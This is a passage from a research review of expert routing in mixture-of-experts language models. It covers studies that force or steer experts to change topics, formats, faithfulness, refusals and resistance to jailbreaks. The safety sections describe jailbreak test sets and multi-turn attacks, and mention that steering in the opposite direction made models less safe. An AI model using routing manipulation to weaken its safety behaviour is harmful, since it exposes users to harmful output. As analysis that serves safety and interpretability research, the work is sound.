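Evidence is mixed on whether removing experts that seem to store a fact affects only that fact. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that removing the experts identified for a question left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer it in any language in 69 of 381 cases. Removing experts identified for a different question disrupted answers only 2 to 3 percent more often than removing random experts. The effect was therefore fairly specific to the question, although removing random experts also did some damage. The paper suggests that several pieces of knowledge may share an expert.

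Other removal experiments suggest that most single experts are dispensable at any one token. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the selected expert with the largest gate weight at one OLMoE layer at a time. Prediction loss rose by 0.03 or less at five of the six layers tested, and by 0.08 at the last. Removing seven of the eight selected experts raised the loss by less than 0.09 at those five layers and by 0.43 at the last, where a minority of tokens accounted for most of the increase. The bracket expert is in this last layer, so it may be unusually well placed to affect the output.

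Different combinations of experts can also produce similar outputs. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) compared the combined outputs of the experts selected before and after merging changed a model's routing, using the same hidden state for both. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 to 0.98, but even the most similar pair of dropped and added experts averaged 0.04 to 0.10. Some of the similarity between the combined outputs came from experts included in both selections, but with random replacements and the same overlap, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.15 lower.

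Promoting an expert may strongly affect the model's behaviour even if removing it has little effect. The other selected experts can compensate for a removed expert, but they may not cancel the contribution that a promoted one adds. Weak effects from removal are therefore stronger evidence against controlling behaviour by removing single experts than against controlling it by promoting them.

If meaning lies in paths, changing one layer should do little, because each expert along a path also contributes to other meanings. Controlling behaviour would require changing many layers at once. The first results are consistent with this. Athmaram and colleagues found no reliable, selective effect from removing one expert, and much stronger effects from steering a band of middle layers than from steering a few shared experts. But small, independent effects would also add up over more layers. To show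 that the path itself matters, an experiment would have to compare a path that tokens actually follow with an equally long series of experts that are each associated with the concept but that no token passes through in sequence.

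## What changes when a model is forced onto chosen experts?

Athmaram, Rao and Ma forced Qwen3-30B-A3B onto chosen experts at many layers while it was writing. They measured the model's next-token probabilities and the text it produced. Steering toward a format changed both, while steering toward a topic changed the probabilities but hardly affected the text.

### Building a path and forcing tokens onto it

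To build a path for a topic such as religion, Athmaram and colleagues chose tokens that clearly express it, including "prayer", "scripture" and "faith". They ran each token through the model and recorded its highest-scoring expert at every layer. The target at each layer is the expert that comes first for the most tokens. A made-up example with three layers shows how this works:

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
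|---|---|---|---|
| prayer | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| scripture | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| faith | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| **Target path** | **5** | **9** | **4** |

None of the three tokens follows the target path from start to finish, and the same is probably true of the real paths. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an average of 64 percent of a concept's words shared the same top expert at each steered layer. If the layers were independent, fewer than one word in a thousand would match the target at all 16 layers. The layers are not independent, but a target path is closer to a list of experts associated with a concept than to a route that tokens naturally take. So the experiments can't show whether the sequence matters beyond the individual experts in it.

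To steer the model, the researchers added 8 to the target expert's logit in each of layers 16 to 31 at every generation step. The router still chose the other seven experts. In the softmax, this bias multiplies the target's weight relative to any other selected expert's by e⁸, about 3,000.

For the same preceding text, layer 16, the first steered layer, receives the same hidden state as it would in the unmodified model. Layer 17 receives a hidden state that the forced expert at layer 16 has already changed, so its router may fill the seven free places differently. Athmaram and colleagues write that each expert receives the same input as before, which is strictly true only at layer 16.

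Replacing an expert can change which experts later layers select, but this rerouting may matter little on average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, replaced one selected expert at each of two or three layers in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and measured how much the score gap between two possible answers changed. When they kept the original experts at all later layers, the changes were on average 91 to 93 percent as large as when those layers could reroute. However, these interventions were much smaller than a forced path.

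Almost any disturbance of routing changes the output somewhat. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that as random noise in the routing grows, the model's original first choice for the next token falls further down its ranking. Athmaram and colleagues therefore compared each target path with a random path with the same bias and one randomly drawn expert per layer.

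### From Python types to strings of digits

The format test uses the colons whose natural paths Ye and colleagues had plotted. Athmaram and colleagues forced a colon that introduces a data type in Python code onto the path of a colon in clock times, this time at layers 8 to 39. The model continued one prompt with "float = f(3.0)" without steering and with "040610000061" when steered.

The share of digits among the characters written rose from 0.087 in the unmodified model to 0.792 with the chosen experts, compared with 0.018 for the random path. The paper's main figure is a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the random path suppressed digits. The increase over the unmodified model was still very large, at about ninefold.

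However, none of the four printed examples of steered text, which include "188108824081" and "843.01 in,002", reads as a clock time. The path made the model write digits, but not in the format of a time. The model's predictions remained varied, so it was not stuck on one token. Across all six ways of steering one use of the colon toward another, the target use's typical tokens were 2 to 40 times as probable as under a random path.

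### Religion words became more probable but rarely appeared

A topic path built from the token "prayer" might only make the model repeat "prayer". To rule this out, the researchers built the religion path from Chinese tokens and measured the probability of English religion words, which share no tokens with the Chinese ones. They also used a second list of English words that they had not used to build the path.

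Across 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", the religion path made religion words on the first list 7.1 times as probable as the random path did, and those on the second list 12.4 times. The effect was positive for 54 of the 60 prompts on the first list and 57 on the second, and it was larger than for any of 30 different random paths. Many words became more probable, including "gospel", "disciple" and "blessing". A money path made money words 3.6 times as probable as the random path did, but had no effect on the second list of money words.

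The experts on the religion path therefore encode something that Chinese and English religion words share. A router that sorted tokens only by identity would send them to the same experts only by chance.

But the total probability of all the religion words on the list was tiny, rising from 0.12 to 0.83 percent. The ratio between these is close to 7.1, so the 0.12 percent figure appears to be for the random path. In a later test on 60 prompts, the unmodified model gave religion words a probability of 0.29 percent, so the increase over normal behaviour is probably smaller than that ratio suggests.

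The generated text hardly changed. Money words made up about 1 percent of the text under the money path, no more than under a random path. This is less surprising given how small the probabilities are. If a model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, a 0.83 percent chance of a religion word at each token gives about one religion word in every six continuations of 20 tokens. Religion words may never appear if the model always picks the most probable token.

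Selecting different experts can shift the probability of the next token, but this would rarely change the text unless the choice of token was uncertain. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 32 alternative selections of experts at one layer for each token in correct solutions to maths problems. For 79 percent of tokens at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the correct next token had an average probability above 90 percent across these alternatives. For the 7 percent where the average was at most 50 percent, the best alternative raised the probability from 40 to 61 percent.

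### Why did the digits persist?

Athmaram and colleagues propose that formats appear in the text because they reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, the digit becomes part of the context and makes another digit more likely. They tested this on 30 prompts by steering only some of the 12 tokens in each continuation. The last column below is a rough estimate of the result if steering affected only the steered tokens. It assumes that tokens are equally long and averages the results for full steering and no steering, weighted by the share of tokens steered.

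| Tokens steered | Digit share | Estimate without reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| First four | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Fifth to twelfth | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| All twelve | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Steering the first four tokens produced nearly twice as many digits as estimated, so the effect continued after steering stopped. When steering began at the fifth token, the share of digits was lower than estimated. By then the model had written four tokens of ordinary code, which probably made it more likely to continue with code.

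This is consistent with older work on repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more times a sentence has already appeared, the more likely a model is to repeat it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition more generally as hard to escape once it has begun.

However, the test doesn't isolate the written digits as the cause. The steered tokens also leave altered hidden states in the later layers, and attention can pass these on to later tokens. Inserting the same digits into the prompt of an unmodified model would separate the two explanations.

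The claim that topics don't reinforce themselves is only a hypothesis, since the researchers didn't repeat the test with religion words. It may be wrong, because a sentence that already mentions a gospel seems more likely to mention a disciple next. The difference between formats and topics could instead come from how strongly steering initially promotes each. Steering layers 16 to 31 with a bias of 8 raised the probability of tokens typical of clock times to 46 percent, compared with 0.83 percent for religion words. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could write the first religion word for the model and see whether more follow.

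### Which concepts steer, and at which layers?

A repeat of the topic test covered nine concepts. Religion words reached 20 times the random level, money words 6.3 times and law words 2.4 times, though steering towards law had no effect on a second list of law words. Steering towards medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time did not work reliably. The religion ratio is almost three times the one in the first test, so the ratios show the order of the concepts more reliably than the exact size of the effect.

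No explanation so far accounts for the order. Neither the distinctiveness nor the rarity of a concept's words predicted how easily it could be steered, with a correlation of 0.11 for each. The researchers had also predicted that religion and astronomy would have more distinctive words than two deliberately vague concepts, objects and actions, but they measured the opposite. A concept also doesn't need a clear path to be steered, since money's words went to the same expert only 48 percent of the time.

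Some of the weaker paths raised the odds of another topic's words more than their own. The nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about five and lowered the odds of nature words by a third. The law path raised religion words slightly more than law words. Only the religion and money paths raised their own topic's words the most. Religion words may therefore be unusually easy to raise, which would make religion a poor guide to the effect on an average topic.

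The effects came mainly from the middle layers. In tests that steered eight layers at a time, steering two middle groups raised religion words to 3.5 and 8.4 times the random level, and steering the other groups had no effect. For clock times, steering the middle layers gave the target tokens a probability of 42 percent, compared with 8 percent for early layers and 9 percent for late ones.

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* supports the importance of these layers and the transfer from Chinese to English. It found that expert use is most similar across languages in the middle layers. It identified experts that a model used often for maths in English, then gently raised their logits while the model solved maths problems in other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, boosting 22 experts in the middle layers raised average accuracy in ten languages from 76.4 to 78.0 percent. Boosting experts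 slightly outside the chosen layers made results worse. The gain was small, but it shows that changing expert selection can affect whether answers are correct as well as the form of the text.

The topic effect also needed many layers. Steering only the few experts shared by a concept's Chinese and English words gave 2 to 4 times the random level, while steering the whole middle band gave 17 to 28 times. A single layer's choice of experts often matters little in ordinary use too. *UniPool* (2026) replaced the router's choices with random ones at a single layer in the deeper half of three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

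### Does the expert matter, or only its weight?

Logit steering has the known drawback of inflating the target expert's gate weight, and the inflation was severe here. An expert that naturally ranks first has a weight of about 0.42, but the bias raised the target's weight to about 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the other seven experts combined. At each steered layer, the model was therefore running something close to a single expert, which it would almost never do by itself.

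This extra weight matters separately from selection. With a bias of 6, the target already had the highest logit at every steered layer, but increasing the bias to 8 still raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 14 to 46 percent. *Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) similarly found that keeping OLMoE's selected experts fixed and changing only their weights for each token could improve its predictions.

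Athmaram and colleagues tested whether a large weight on any expert would be enough to make religion words more likely. They forced either the religion expert or a random expert into the selection at a range of weights. With the religion expert, the probability of religion words rose from 0.25 percent at the lowest weight to 1.4 percent at the highest. With the random expert, it never rose above the unmodified model's 0.29 percent.

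The random expert might have failed because the router seldom selects it or because its output is small, so the religion path was also compared with experts matched on one of these properties at a time. Forcing the religion path made religion words 3.7 times as probable as forcing experts that the router selects equally often, and 6.6 times as probable as forcing experts with equally large outputs. On the second word list, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5. Neither property alone therefore explains the religion experts' effect, though the ratio of 1.5 shows only a modest advantage over experts with equally large outputs.

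The effect was weaker at realistic weights. With the weight set to 0.42 (about 0.55 after the model rescaled the weights), religion words were 3.45 times as probable as in the unmodified model, but the increase on the second word list was not statistically significant. With the weight set to 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts (about 0.27 after rescaling), there was no increase. The effect therefore depended on giving the right expert an unusually large share of the output, as well as selecting it.

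### Mixed results in three other models

The researchers also built paths for six concepts in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

| Model | Experts used per token | Concepts with their own path | Religion words relative to random path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 of 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 6 of 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 of 6 | 0.2 times |

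The table doesn't support Athmaram and colleagues' conclusion that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. OLMoE has a separate path for every concept and barely responds, while Qwen1.5-MoE has only three and responds more strongly. They suggest that DeepSeek-V2-Lite resists steering partly because it has shared experts, but that can't be the whole explanation because Qwen1.5-MoE has one too.

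The effect of forcing a model onto chosen experts depends on how the model calculates gate weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the weights of the selected experts to add up to one, but OLMoE doesn't. The bias therefore raised OLMoE's total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98, which made the experts' combined output much larger than normal. With the output this large, the clock-time path didn't increase the share of digits.

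When the researchers kept the total at its normal value, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The steered text was also very unnatural. The unmodified model assigned it a typical probability of about 0.3 percent per token, compared with about 45 percent for its own continuations.

The religion path failed in OLMoE even with this correction. Religion words were slightly more probable than with a random path but no more probable than in the unmodified model. Of the 60 steered outputs, 1 contained a religion word, compared with 5 of 60 without steering.

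### Removing experts that the model chose itself

Forcing an expert to run can show what it is able to do, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. To study that reliance, Athmaram and colleagues removed one target expert at one layer when the router had selected it naturally. They used 64 fill-in-the-blank prompts per concept and compared the results with those from removing a similar non-target expert.

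The results were inconclusive. Removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the comparison expert, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. For clock times, the model had already assigned a probability of 99.98 percent to the right kind of token, so there was little room to see a difference.

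The other selected experts may have compensated, as they did when researchers removed most of OLMoE's active experts at one layer. The way the targets were chosen may also be a problem. *From Observation to Intervention* tested three models and found that how often an expert runs did not reliably predict how much removing it would hurt the model at a particular token. An expert that often runs on religion words may therefore contribute little to predicting them.

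Some individual experts do make a specific contribution. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave models incomplete factual statements such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They disrupted each model's representation of the subject, then restored parts of its normal computation to see which brought back its preference for the right answer.

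In the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring one expert at layer 44 recovered about half as much of the preference as restoring the whole layer's expert output. In Mixtral, the singled-out expert did worse than the other active expert, but the router's chosen pair did better than other pairs. Whether a single expert is the right unit to remove may therefore depend on the model. Layer 44 is well outside the band where religion steering worked, which suggests that different layers matter for different tasks.

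### Tiny experts with clearer roles

Single experts had much clearer effects in an unusual small model. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, by Ternovtsii and Bilak, describes a model that represents each token and each expert as a point in a 64-dimensional space. The router selects the experts whose points are closest in direction to the token's. Each layer has 1,024 experts and routes each token through three rounds of selection, with four experts per round.

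Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to that state. The researchers compared this vector with the model's vocabulary to see which words each expert promotes. For example, one expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". They judged about 15 percent of the experts to be clear specialists and 65 percent to be moderately polysemantic, although the paper's abstract calls these experts monosemantic by construction.

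The "bank" test, in which the river and finance senses used mostly different experts, compared only one pair of phrases. The two phrases shared one of four experts in the first two rounds (14 percent overlap) and two of four in the third (33 percent).

The interventions are more informative:

- **Steering.** Moving a token's position toward the expert for time words raised the probability of such words on 98 percent of 44 prompts. The median increase was 321 percent. Across ten categories the effect varied widely, and it was only about 20 percent for military and legal words.
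- **Suppression.** Blocking one expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 percent, and blocking another lowered that of place names by 23 percent. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect.
- **Rewriting.** Replacing the fixed vector of the place-name expert lowered the probability of place names by 46 percent on relevant prompts and had no effect on unrelated ones.

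The suppression test used a weak control. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but a token uses at most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so it usually would not have used the blocked expert. Rewriting gives better evidence because it changes what an expert contributes without changing the rule that selects it.

These results may not carry over to standard models. The model has about 80 million parameters and learned only from Wikipedia articles. Each of its experts is equivalent to a single neuron, whereas one OLMoE expert contains 1,024. Steering an expert in this model is therefore more like steering one neuron in a standard model. Ternovtsii and Bilak found comparable steering effects in a version with an ordinary linear router, so the clear effects are more likely due to the small size of the experts than to the geometric router.

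Learned routing also adds little to this model's quality. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, found that fixing the experts' positions at random values before training raised perplexity only from 33.9 to 35.0. All the interventions were measured by their effect on next-token probabilities, so it is unknown whether they would have changed a longer piece of text.

### Form, topic and behaviour

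In the religion experiment, a path built from Chinese words made a wide range of English words with related meanings more likely, and matched experts had weaker effects. This is hard to reconcile with the view that experts do only token-level work. It is evidence against premise 2 of the argument for limited control, at least for some concepts in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

It is much weaker evidence against premise 3, that selecting experts changes word choice and format but not traits such as honesty or refusal, because digits are a matter of format, and "gospel" and "disciple" are word choices. A model could write about religion honestly or dishonestly, and it could refuse a dangerous request without using distinctive vocabulary. To test premise 3, researchers need to choose experts by comparing different behaviours, as Fayyaz and colleagues did.

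If self-reinforcement does determine which changes appear in the text, some behaviours may be easier to steer than others. A refusal often begins with a stock phrase that makes the rest of the refusal likely, so steering briefly at the start might be enough, as it was for digits. A false statement in the middle of an otherwise normal answer has no such opening, so steering toward dishonesty might have to succeed separately at each point where the model could tell the truth.

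## Can experts linked to a behaviour be used to control it?

SteerMoE, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, tests premise 3 by changing experts linked to a behaviour rather than to a topic or format. It raised six models' faithfulness to documents by up to 27 percentage points and their safety by up to 20, though most of the gains were much smaller. The experts it linked to safety may instead be linked to the wording of refusals.

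### How SteerMoE picks and changes experts

SteerMoE starts from pairs of texts that show opposite behaviours. While the model processes them, the method records which experts each token uses. It then calculates every expert's activation rate in each set of texts:

p₁ = tokens in the first set that use the expert / all tokens in the first set

The rate for the second set, p₂, works the same way. The difference between the two is the expert's score:

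Δ = p₁ − p₂

Fayyaz and colleagues call this the risk difference, a term from statistics. An expert that processes 300 of 1,000 tokens in the first set and 100 of 1,000 in the second scores 0.2. They preferred a difference to a ratio because ratios exaggerate the importance of rarely used experts. An increase from 1 use to 50 gives a larger ratio than an increase from 10,000 to 50,000, but the smaller increase may be noise.

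To encourage the first behaviour, SteerMoE promotes the experts with the highest scores, suppresses those with the lowest, or does both. It applies the same changes to every token:

1. It replaces each router logit with the logarithm of the expert's softmax probability. This puts all layers on a common scale and keeps the gaps between experts the same.
2. It moves each promoted expert just above the highest score in its layer, for example by 0.01.
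3. It moves each suppressed expert just below the lowest score.
4. The model then selects experts and computes gate weights as usual.

In the toy router from the first section, the logits were 2, 1, 1.5 and −2. Promoting expert 4 with SteerMoE would put it 0.01 above expert 1, and the two would run with nearly equal weights, whereas the bias of 8 gave expert 4 a weight of 0.98. SteerMoE therefore avoids the most extreme gate weights, although two promoted experts in one Mixtral layer would still take both available places.

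For safety, Fayyaz and colleagues promoted between 5 and 20 experts per model and suppressed none. For faithfulness, they mostly suppressed experts: 500 of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 100 of 256 in Mixtral, where they also promoted 10. Qwen3's fluency fell much sooner when they promoted more experts than when they suppressed more. They explain that a model can replace a suppressed expert with a similar one, while a promoted expert runs even on tokens it doesn't suit.

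They recommend choosing these numbers separately for each model and task, by trying several values and comparing task performance and fluency. They don't mention a separate set of prompts for this step, so some of the gains may come from tuning on the benchmarks themselves.

### Following a document

To find experts linked to faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues made pairs of texts from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. One text in each pair contained the passage and the question, and the other contained only the question. They compared routing on the question's tokens, which were the same in both texts.

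This design rules out token identity as the explanation. If routing depended only on the token, every expert would score exactly zero, but in gpt-oss-20b the scores reached roughly 0.2 in either direction. However, adding the passage also moves the question to a later position, which can itself affect routing, and gives attention more text to draw on. Comparing the relevant passage with an unrelated one of the same length would isolate the effect of having the answer available.

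Fayyaz and colleagues then tested the steered models on five benchmarks. Three supply documents with altered facts, and a faithful model should still answer from the document. The fourth supplies documents without the sentence that contains the answer, so the right response is "unanswerable". The fifth supplies documents that contradict each other, which the model should point out. MCTest, an ordinary reading test, served as a control. The table gives percentages before and after steering, with the five benchmarks averaged.

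| Model | Faithfulness | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.8 → 68.6 | 95 → 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.2 → 66.8 | 95 → 98 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 44.6 → 52.8 | 98 → 95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.4 → 63.6 | 96 → 92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.6 → 60.8 | 95 → 88 |
| OLMoE | 62.6 → 65.8 | 84 → 83 |

Scores rose in 25 of the 30 comparisons, and the average gain across all 30 was about 7 points. Mixtral gained 27 points on MQuAKE, a benchmark of altered facts, rising from 47 to 74 percent. But its score for recognising unanswerable questions fell from 49 to 28 percent.

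Steering may have made Mixtral more likely to take an answer from the document, whether or not it contained one. The contrast could easily select for this tendency, because every SQuAD passage used to find the experts contained the answer. Suppressing 100 of 256 experts may also have damaged the model, as the drop on MCTest suggests. Neither explanation fits Qwen3 or gpt-oss-120b, which improved on all five benchmarks and did no worse on the control.

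The choice of experts mattered too. Accuracy on MQuAKE rose from 81 to 97 percent when Fayyaz and colleagues used the risk difference to choose 500 Qwen3 experts to suppress, but only to 82 percent when they used an odds ratio. Suppressing hundreds of experts is therefore not enough by itself to produce the larger gain, though this comparison did not include randomly chosen experts.

Faithfulness in this sense differs from honesty. When given a document stating that Google developed the iPod, Qwen3 answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" afterwards. Steering changed which source the model relied on, which in this case made its answer false.

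### Small gains in safety

To study safety, Fayyaz and colleagues used harmful requests from BeaverTails, a dataset in which people have labelled replies as safe or unsafe. They paired each request once with one of 12 stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and once with the unsafe reply from the dataset. This time they compared the routing of the reply tokens.

The tests used four sets of harmful requests and a classifier, Llama Guard 3, that labelled each response safe or unsafe. In 17 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, at least 98 percent of responses were already safe, so there was little to improve. The 20-point gain came from Qwen3 on 60 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 7 to 27 percent, a difference of about 12 responses.

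Mixtral was the only model with room to improve on every set:

| Test set | Prompts | Safe before | Safe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT with a jailbreak | 60 | 12% | 17% |
| TDC2023 | 100 | 74% | 77% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | 66% | 80% |
| AdvBench | 500 | 82% | 86% |

The first two gains amount to about three prompts each, which could be chance. The gain on MaliciousInstruct is more substantial, at 14 prompts.

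In a separate test, all the models steered towards safety still answered all 100 harmless requests, and their fluency hardly changed. But Fayyaz and colleagues measured fluency only on harmless requests, so a garbled response to a harmful request could have counted as safe without lowering the fluency score. They compared the chosen experts with random ones only when steering in the opposite direction, which made models less safe.

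### Refusal or the words of refusal?

In the safety contrast, the two replies differ in wording as well as behaviour, a weakness that the faithfulness contrast avoids. Refusals often contain words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "request", so the method may pick out experts that process or produce these words.

Suppose a router sends "sorry" to expert 7 in every context. If "sorry" makes up a tenth of the tokens in refusals and almost none in other replies, expert 7 would have a risk difference of about 0.1. It would look like a safety expert, although the router would also select it for the "sorry" in "Sorry I'm late".

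Some results fit this explanation. In Qwen3, the token "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 experts most strongly associated with safe replies. Fayyaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts are interpretable, but experts for the vocabulary of apology would produce the same pattern. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest risk differences were about three times as large for safety as for faithfulness, where the tokens matched. The two behaviours also differ in other ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

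There is also evidence against a purely verbal explanation, because the experts with the largest differences were mostly in the middle layers, while routing follows token identity most closely in the first layer. But middle-layer routers also send words with similar meanings or grammatical roles to the same experts, so these experts could still specialise in various kinds of apology.

Successful steering doesn't show how a promoted expert leads the model to refuse. The expert might help the model recognise that a request is harmful, or it might simply make an opening such as "I'm sorry" more likely, after which the rest of the refusal would follow. Fayyaz and colleagues print one steered Mixtral response that either mechanism could have produced. It begins "I'm unable to assist with your request" and goes on to explain the harm.

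The harmless requests don't distinguish the mechanisms either. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of a refusal opening by four. A probability of 40 percent would rise to about 73 percent, but a probability of 0.01 percent, which a harmless request might have, would rise only to 0.04 percent. Steering an expert that encodes no information about harm could therefore make refusal much more likely when the model was already close to refusing, yet have almost no effect on ordinary requests.

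If these are only apology experts, premise 2 still holds, because they do token-level work. Premise 3 still fails for refusal, because the token-level change affects whether the model complies. In practice, though, apology experts would do little to prevent harmful answers that the model begins straight away, or to produce safe answers that aren't refusals.

### What would a convincing test need?

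To show that experts encode a behaviour and that selecting them controls it, an experiment needs four things:

- It should compare routing on the same tokens, or at least on texts with similar wording. A researcher could place the same refusal after harmful and harmless requests, which would show whether the experts respond to harm or only to the refusal's words. Comparing similar prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers would come closer to the decision itself.
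- It should give random experts in the same layers an equally strong push, ideally experts matched for frequency of use and size of output, as in the religion test.
- It should measure the text that the model writes, because a shift in next-token probabilities may never reach the text.
- It should test general ability and ordinary requests, since a model that has become incoherent or refuses everything will also give fewer harmful answers.

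SteerMoE's faithfulness experiment meets the first, third and fourth requirements reasonably well. Its protective safety experiment doesn't use matched tokens or compare the selected experts with random ones. Two later studies examine how models route the prompt, so the wording of the reply doesn't affect the comparison.

### Mixtral's routing of benign and harmful prompts

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, counted how often Mixtral selected each expert for ten benign and ten harmful prompts. For 216 of the 256 experts, the expert's share of the selections in its layer differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two groups. Of the rest, 22 had a larger share on benign prompts and 18 on harmful ones.

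With so few prompts, even these 40 may not have much to do with safety. Two groups of ten benign prompts on different subjects would also differ somewhat in their routing, and Siddiky doesn't report such a comparison. Suppressing small sets of experts changed some of Mixtral's refusals, but in both directions, and the study doesn't compare this with suppressing random experts. Siddiky concludes that safety-related routing in Mixtral is subtle, varies with depth and involves many experts.

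This adds to the suspicion that the wording of replies inflated the differences in SteerMoE's safety contrast. But similar averages don't rule out control through the router, because a few experts could matter greatly at a few tokens, and counts over whole prompts would hide them.

### Steering only while the model reads

*MASCing* describes a method that looks for such experts with a trained predictor instead of counts. It works in three steps:

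1. A small neural network reads the router logits for each token of a prompt, in order, and learns to predict whether the model will show a certain behaviour.
2. An optimisation procedure searches for a limited set of shifts to the logits that would make the network predict the desired behaviour.
3. The method adds these fixed shifts to the real model's logits while it reads the prompt. Once the model starts to write, its router works normally.

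The last step makes a purely verbal explanation less likely, because the method doesn't promote any expert while the model writes "sorry" or "cannot". The method can still influence the first word of the answer, because the model predicts that word from the last token of the prompt. It can also influence later tokens, since they can attend to the altered prompt.

One experiment aimed to stop models from giving personal opinions on political questions. The researchers took questions from international opinion surveys and asked each one in five phrasings. They trained the network to separate political questions on which the model took a position from political questions on which it didn't, so that the network couldn't tell them apart by topic alone. The wording of the two groups wasn't fully matched, and some phrasings may invite opinions more than others. Both groups also contained unrelated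 prompts, which the model had refused in one group and answered in the other, so the network may partly have learned to recognise refusals in general.

Across four models, the share of political questions on which the model took no position rose from 31.8 to 75.4 percent. The increase was smallest for Mixtral, from 46.4 to 63.6 percent. The steered models typically stated that they had no personal opinion and then gave neutral information, and they seldom refused outright.

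A second experiment tested whether seven models could resist jailbreak attempts spread over several turns. The share of conversations without a harmful response rose from 52.5 to 83.9 percent on average, and from 47.6 to 77.2 percent in Mixtral. Against attackers who adapted their messages to the model's replies, the average for three models rose from 30.7 to 74.3 percent. The training contrast was less well matched here, because it compared single refused requests with longer conversations that had led to harmful replies, so the network could have learned to recognise length or format. However, the test used conversations from a different source, so the effect wasn't specific to the training data.

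The most useful controls kept the same shifts but assigned them to different experts, either within each layer or across the whole model. The table gives the percentage of successful responses.

| Behaviour and model | No steering | Chosen experts | Shuffled within layers | Shuffled across model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak defence, Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6 | 80.8 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| Jailbreak defence, Qwen3 | 47.2 | 89.2 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
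| Political neutrality, Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.3 | 78.1 | 58.9 | 33.8 |
| Political neutrality, Qwen3 | 20.2 | 84.3 | 27.6 | 19.4 |

For jailbreak defence, the shuffled shifts made both models perform slightly worse than they did without steering, so the benefit depended on the particular experts and not just on disturbing the router. For political neutrality in Phi-3.5-MoE, more than half of the gain remained when the shifts were applied to other experts in the same layers, so much of that effect came from intervening in the right layers.

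On average, defensive steering raised the refusal rate for benign prompts by 3.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy on three tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following by 3.8 points. Mixtral's accuracy fell most, by 5.3 points. The researchers attribute this to its use of only two experts per token, since replacing one changes half of the expert computation.

These experiments meet more of the four requirements than SteerMoE's safety test, and they are the strongest evidence so far against premise 3. They show that changing expert selection can change whether a model gives an opinion or resists a jailbreak, with limited loss of ability. They don't show that the experts represent neutrality or harm. Neutral answers typically begin with a stock phrase such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", so the steering may work largely by making such an opening more likely.

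### Does SteerMoE's safety result replicate?

*MASCing* also tested SteerMoE on the same multi-turn conversations. SteerMoE raised the average defence rate from 52.5 to only 58.4 percent. Mixtral's rate rose most, from 47.6 to 66.8 percent, while gpt-oss-20b's fell slightly, from 62.0 to 61.2 percent.

This is an independent check, but not an exact replication. Fayyaz and colleagues tested single requests, whereas the new pairs came from different conversations. The rule for changing experts may also have differed. *MASCing* describes SteerMoE as setting logits to plus or minus infinity, but the conference version of SteerMoE moves them just past the highest or lowest score. Harder steering can be less effective. When the researchers forced their own chosen experts into the selection instead of shifting the logits, the average defence rate dropped from 83.9 to 69.0 percent.

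They attribute SteerMoE's weaker result partly to its use of counts, which ignore the order of tokens. To test whether order matters, they trained their predictor on shuffled tokens. For political neutrality in Qwen3, shuffling lowered the predictor's accuracy only from 85.0 to 81.4 percent, but the resulting shifts kept the model neutral on 34.7 percent of questions instead of 84.3 percent.

Routing patterns can therefore predict a behaviour well without revealing which experts to change. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) similarly finds that routing statistics don't reliably identify the experts that carry a model's refusal signal.

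### Steering toward English experts

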